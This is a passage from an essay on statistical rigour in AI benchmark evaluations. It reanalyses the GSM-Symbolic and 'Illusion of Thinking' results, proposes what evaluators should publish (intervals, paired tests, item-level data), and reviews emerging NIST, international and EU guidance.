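As evidence that models did worse on the new versions, Mirzadeh and colleagues cited the original scores of 21 of the 25 models, which were often more than one standard deviation from the average of the new scores. This comparison isn't a significance test. When Ivanova and colleagues ran one for each model, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better.

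This does not show that the other 21 were equally good on both. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so a model near 80% had to drop about 8 points for the decline to be significant. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive because both sets of questions came from the same templates, but the paper didn't provide the question-level results needed for one.

Ivanova and colleagues looked at the models together. Because related models don't provide independent evidence, they chose seven of the 25, one from each family, that were reasonably independent of each other. The decline had a p-value of 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They called this weak evidence that the decline was real.

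Even a real decline may not come from poor reasoning. The paper's example template allows only numbers from 100 to 500, but the original question has 62 toys, so the template can't reproduce the question it came from. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder. Ivanova and colleagues measured two small models' error rates in addition and applied them to this template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers alone would lower accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with an actual decline of 5.9 points across the whole test. For Llama3-8B-instruct, they would lower it by only 0.8 points. One template can't show how common the problem was, but the paper did not address it.

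The NoOp result held up. All 25 models did significantly worse when questions contained an irrelevant remark, and the p-value across seven models was 0.016, the lowest this test can give for seven. The drop was too large for chance or a few arithmetic slips to explain. It is less certain that the drop shows an inability to reason. Ivanova and colleagues suggest telling the models that some information may be irrelevant, to test whether they had merely assumed that everything in a school problem matters.

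Four of the six researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic* published a second paper on reasoning in June 2025. It cites the first paper but not the reanalysis, though its main result was too large to attribute to chance.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) claimed that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once problems become complex enough. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. The researchers saw this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

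"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks. Models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one.

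The study used 25 samples for each model and puzzle size, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and failed completely with larger stacks. If a model solves all 25 samples at one size and none of 25 at another, the p-value for the difference is below one in a trillion. More samples would not have answered the critics, who disputed what the failures meant.

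*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three main objections:

- The models ran out of room. If a move takes about eight tokens to write, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need more than 64,000 tokens. The prompt also told models to write out complete lists of moves while thinking, which uses up the limit sooner. A model that recognised this might sensibly stop early, which would explain the shorter chains of thought.
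- Some puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to do something that can't be done.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple repetitive solution, however long it is, while a short River Crossing solution may take a lot of searching.

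Other critics argued that a constant error rate could look like a collapse on a chart, without any sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the 31 moves for five disks on 73% of attempts, the 255 moves for eight disks on 8%, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The removed River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable, but Shojaee and colleagues said that the puzzle's structure changes at that size because the boat needs to hold four people.

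Their reply on output limits is much stronger. In Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where a full solution takes only 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40, long before the model could have reached its output limit. River Crossing scores mostly collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

They tested whether accumulated errors explained the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It still collapsed, and slightly sooner, failing every time at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a constant error rate, because a model can make mistakes at a steady rate without any randomness. Two other observations are better evidence against a constant rate: Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with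 ten, and its River Crossing solutions failed after about four moves.

A hostile reviewer would also have a small question about the 18.2%, since no number of successes out of 25 gives that figure, although 4 out of 22 does. The researchers say they filtered out answers that didn't follow the requested format, which may explain the difference. Readers would need the number of answers removed at each puzzle size to judge whether the filter affected the results.

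The remaining finding is narrower than the original claim. Several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out the moves of medium-sized puzzles, even when the answer would easily fit within their output limit. The revised version reports that giving them the algorithm didn't help on either the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle, so the models were apparently failing to carry out a method they had already been given.

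Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means. The *Comment* argues that evaluators should accept other forms of answer, such as a program that generates the moves, to separate understanding a method from executing it. Shojaee and colleagues refuse to allow tools, which they compare to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different abilities, so an evaluator could have run both and reported the results separately.

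### What critics had to work with

METR listed the ways its tasks differ from real work, and Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning, but Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a broad conclusion about reasoning from school problems. A general statement of limitations would not have alerted readers to the specific faults found later: a penalty in METR's fitting program, a template that excluded its own original numbers, and a puzzle whose boat was too small.

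METR was the most open about problems that weakened its own results. It published all three conflicting horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol when it could have reported only the 11.3 hours from its standard rule. It also released its analysis code and raw results, which let Fithian and ErnestScribbler recalculate the horizons under other assumptions. Most of the tasks remain private to keep developers from training on them, so outsiders can't check those tasks for faults.

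Critics of the Apple papers often needed no model results. They could see from the printed template that the numbers had changed, and they could work out from the puzzle rules which puzzles were unsolvable and how long the answers would be. When critics could not settle a question, they lacked specific data. Ivanova and colleagues needed the answers to individual questions to run a paired test, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

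## What should be published, and how strict should the standard be?

Ivanova and colleagues could not run a paired test on the GSM-Symbolic results because the paper did not give scores for individual questions. For A and B, four counts would be enough: both models solved 240 tasks, only A solved 70, only B solved 50, and neither solved 140. Readers can use them to recompute the two scores, the lead, its interval and McNemar's test. The counts fit on one line, and publishing them discloses nothing about the tasks.

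If models A and B are each run five times, their results can be published as a grid of 36 numbers, with one cell for each combination of the number of times A solved a task (0 to 5) and the number of times B did. Each cell gives the number of tasks with that combination. Readers can calculate the run-to-run noise from this grid. If the tasks come in groups, readers also need to know each task's group, so a file with one row per task is better.

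### The publication package

The table lists what an evaluator should publish and the objection that each part answers.

| What to publish | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and how the evaluator chose the tasks | The claim goes further than the data |
| Numbers of tasks, groups and runs, and the rule for stopping | The sample is smaller than it looks |
| An interval for each score, with its level and method | Chance produced the score |
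| The task-by-task difference, with its own interval | Chance produced the lead |
| Model versions, provider, dates, harness, prompts, sampling settings, internet access, and limits on time, tokens and memory | The setup produced the lead |
| The judge's prompt, and its error rates on each model measured against human labels | The grader favoured A |
| Excluded tasks and attempts, the reasons, and the score with them left in | The evaluator dropped inconvenient tasks |
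| The dated plan, and every variant and comparison tried | The evaluator picked this result from many |
| Task-level results for every run | The calculation or the choice of test is wrong |
| Transcripts | Crashes, copied answers or faulty tasks explain the score |

For the first row, an evaluator can use NIST's terms and say whether the score estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

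Other reporting lists overlap heavily with this one. Ortin also asks for the number of tokens used and, where the provider allows one, the random seed. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends reporting the "aggregation unit", meaning whether each data point is an attempt, a task or a whole run. Reporting this would immediately expose the pooling mistake.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends the most disclosure. It argues that evaluators should release every task's content, test conditions, responses and score statistics by default, because an average score can hide bad tasks. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 tasks. However, OpenEval draws on widely used benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that releasing tasks is feasible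 when evaluators have good reason to keep them secret.

Few people will read thousands of transcripts, but software can help them choose which ones to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes AI scanners that flag suspicious transcripts for people to check. Reviewers using the scanners confirmed flaws in widely used benchmarks, including some that would have been hard to find by reading transcripts at random. The scanners' performance varied with the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the AI model doing the scanning, so a benchmark may still be flawed even if a scanner finds nothing.

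### Drawing the error bars

A's standard error is 2.17 points. A bar of one standard error on each side of its score runs from 59.8% to 64.2%, while the 95% interval runs from 57.7% to 66.3%. The shorter bar makes the score look about twice as precise, but such bars miss the true value about a third of the time. If a company's threshold were 59%, the shorter bar would lie entirely above it, yet a model with a true success rate of exactly 59% would score 62% or more about 9% of the time.

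Developers often don't specify whether their error bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo points out that Scale AI prints a margin after each score without defining it. Anthropic labels some recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could describe either. If the resampling stays within problems, the bars reflect only run-to-run noise and would be too short for a claim about new problems even if Anthropic doubled them.

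Separate error bars for A and B can't show whether A is ahead, whatever their length. If B had solved none of the tasks that A failed, the bars would look the same, but the 4-point lead would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A chart that compares two models should therefore plot the difference between their scores, with its 95% interval and a line at zero.

Arawjo would also replace hard-edged bars with ones that fade out, because viewers tend to treat the end of a bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. A's bar would be solid from 57.7% to 66.3% and fade through the 99% interval (56.4% to 67.6%) to the 99.9% interval (54.9% to 69.1%). He would still report standard errors, but in the text or a table.

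### The A and B result in two wordings

The headline is "A beats B by 4 points". After one run of each model, the evaluator can defend this:

> A and B each ran once on the same 500 tasks. A solved 62% and B solved 58%, a difference of 4.0 points (paired 95% confidence interval −0.3 to 8.3; McNemar's mid-p test, p = 0.07). This does not establish that A is better at tasks of this kind.

If the lead still averaged 4 points after five runs, the headline would stay the same, but the defensible version would become:

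> We ran A and B five times each on the same 500 tasks. On average, A solved 4.0 percentage points more of the tasks than B (95% confidence interval for tasks of this kind 0.5 to 7.5; p = 0.025). Assuming that these 500 resemble a random sample of tasks of this kind, A was better at such tasks in this harness. We named this comparison in advance as the main one.

Five runs would support the claim that A beats B, but not that it does so by 4 points, since the true lead could be half a point. If the evaluator had picked this comparison out of ten, they would have to say so, and drop the claim that A was better unless the difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. After one run, an honest headline could be as short as "A scores higher than B, but the gap could be chance."

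### What authorities ask for

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the contents "preliminary best practices" and presents them for voluntary adoption. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond a benchmark's scope. Error bars of one standard error would satisfy the first recommendation.

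On task-level data, the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 recommends only that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted by Princeton University researchers in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement instead of an option. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. They call the findings preliminary. Their requirement is right for claims about whether an agent succeeds consistently, but one run per task can still give a valid interval for average success if there are many tasks.

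In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published guidance for independent evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) calls for "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", several trials per task, and model judges "validated against human judgements on a representative sample". It also says evaluators should keep full logs and "clear records of which settings were tried, which were discarded". This is a weaker requirement than publishing the records, because outsiders benefit only if someone gives them access.

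The Network's guidance leaves out studies of uplift, which measure how much AI helps people do something. In November, NIST opened comments on a separate draft about those studies, as it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the term is now also in the name of the NIST centre responsible.

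None of these documents binds anyone. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because companies that choose to sign it can use it to show that they meet their legal duties for general-purpose models under the AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from what the evaluator meant to measure and not from a flaw in the test. External validity means the result carries over to real conditions.

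STREAM, the list of reporting criteria for chemical and biological evaluations, is voluntary. Conference checklists require authors to answer a question about error bars, but they may answer "No" and explain why, as *Automating ML for Science* did.

No one appears to have audited the 2026 system cards against any of these documents. The 2025 check against STREAM found that Google's and Anthropic's reports missed many of its criteria. The unlabelled bars that Arawjo found suggest that company reports still fall short.

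### Cost, delay and secrecy

Most of the package costs very little, because the evaluator already has the counts, the settings and the list of what they tried. The main expenses are repeated runs, human labels and new tasks. For long agent tasks at $20 an attempt, running both models five times instead of once takes 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000, which raises the cost from $20,000 to $100,000.

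Evaluators can run the test in stages, starting with a few tasks to find bugs and then running each model once on the full set. A second run shows whether further runs would help. Under the earlier assumptions about A and B, even unlimited runs would leave a 3.3-point margin of error on the lead if the claim covers all tasks of this kind. If two runs put the lead at 2 points, the evaluator should stop repeating the test and either write new tasks or report that the test can't separate the models.

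Ortin's method of adding runs until the interval is narrow enough also saves money, but only if the interval matches the claim. Ortin demonstrated it by running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small Qwen model on HumanEval's 164 problems at least 30 times each, until each 95% interval was no more than 1 point wide. Gemini needed 30 runs and Qwen 67. Ortin makes clear that Gemini's interval, 92.9% to 93.8%, applies only to those 164 problems. His figures imply that for similar problems in general, the margin was about 3.8 points after one run and 3.2 after 30, so the other 29 runs reduced it by only about 0.6 points.

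Stopping when a p-value looks good is riskier, because every look is another chance of a false alarm. Medical trials deal with this by setting a stricter threshold in advance. With five equally spaced looks, stopping only at a p-value below about 0.016 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

Delay matters because developers replace models within weeks, and a careful result about an old model may no longer interest anyone. But the one-run wording above takes no extra time, so an evaluator can use it to publish a preliminary result on the day the run ends and add the five-run version later. The tasks, their groups, the code and the analysis plan also carry over to the next model, but the judge's error rates don't, because a judge may err differently on each model.

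Secrecy is harder to deal with, because published tasks can end up in training data and transcripts may contain dangerous instructions. FedScoop describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale AI's Max Fenkell said the company had to hold the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Releasing every question by default would defeat the purpose of such a benchmark.

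The evaluator can still publish scores without content, such as the grid of 36 numbers or a file with arbitrary codes in place of task names. Outside reviewers can read the tasks and transcripts in confidence and publish their conclusions. On the day it releases the result, the evaluator can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. Reviewers can use the hash later to confirm that nobody has altered the files, but not that the files are complete.

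When reviewers have confidential access, readers have to trust them. The report should therefore name the reviewers and disclose who chose and paid them, what they could not see, and whether the developer could read their conclusions before publication. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI could read the conclusions of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

### When checks become pass marks

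A result can include every part of the package and still be wrong. Suppose A leads because it memorized the answers to 20 tasks. The lead will recur across five runs, will probably persist under other prompts, and will match the preregistered prediction.

*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) argues that AI tools that screen scientific papers should not use heuristics such as replication as quality filters. The argument applies equally well to evaluation reports. False results can replicate reliably when measurement error is much larger than sampling error, and a real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small. Hullman is also wary of counting how many reasonable analyses support a claim. Those analyses aren't a random sample, so model A leading in 70% of them doesn't mean it has a 70% chance of being better.

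Pass marks also change what people work on. If reviewers reward preregistration and replication, researchers will put more effort into those and less into choosing the right estimand, which is harder for a reviewer to check. Researchers may be rewarded for preregistering even if no reviewer reads the plan. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, which found that only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration.

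Hullman accepts automatic checks that test whether a paper is what it claims to be, such as whether the published code and data reproduce the published numbers. She wants people who propose other checks to state what each is supposed to reveal, how it should affect the decision and when it would mislead.

This suggests being strict about disclosure and flexible about what the results must show. A reviewer can fairly reject a report that omits the number of runs or hides the excluded tasks. Requiring every result to have five runs, a registered plan and the same winner under every prompt would exclude useful exploratory work and still let through A's memorised answers.

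Sensible guidance can do damage if people apply it mechanically. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of tasks to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 500 tasks, that would leave 100 to 150 for the final score and widen the margin of error on A's lead from 4.3 points to between 7.8 and 9.6. The guidance describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, but a reviewer working from a checklist might treat them as a requirement.

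### How strict, and for whom?

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. A programmer choosing between A and B for next week's work can reasonably pick A after one run if the two cost the same, since a mistake would do little harm. The company with the 60% threshold needs more evidence before it goes without extra safeguards. If A had scored 55%, the upper end of its interval would be 59.4%, just below the threshold. Because that margin is thin and the decision exposes other people to harm, the company should have an outsider check the grader and the setup before relying on the result. A regulator that wants to block a release should expect a legal challenge and needs the full set of evidence, preferably with an independent rerun.

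People tend to check results more carefully when they dislike them. Suppose the grader wrongly rejected ten correct answers from each model. B's developer reviews B's failures, finds the ten errors, and has them corrected. A's lead falls from 4 points to 2, although every correction was right. Correcting both models' grades would have kept the lead at 4. An evaluator can prevent this by deciding in advance how much to check, then drawing the same random sample of tasks for both models, including both passes and failures. The evaluator should also hide the models' names from the checkers.

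The same applies to safety findings. A developer who wants an alarming transcript replicated before acting on it should not accept 60 trials without a failure as proof of safety, because the failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

A demand for rigour can also be a way to delay publication. B's developer might insist that nobody publish a ranking until the test can reliably detect a 1-point lead. With one run of each model, that would take about 18,700 tasks, more than anyone is likely to write. The evaluator can fairly ask the developer what result would satisfy them, and whether they would demand the same of a result that favoured B. In the meantime, the evaluator can publish the 500-task result with its interval and state that the test was too small to reliably detect a 1-point lead.
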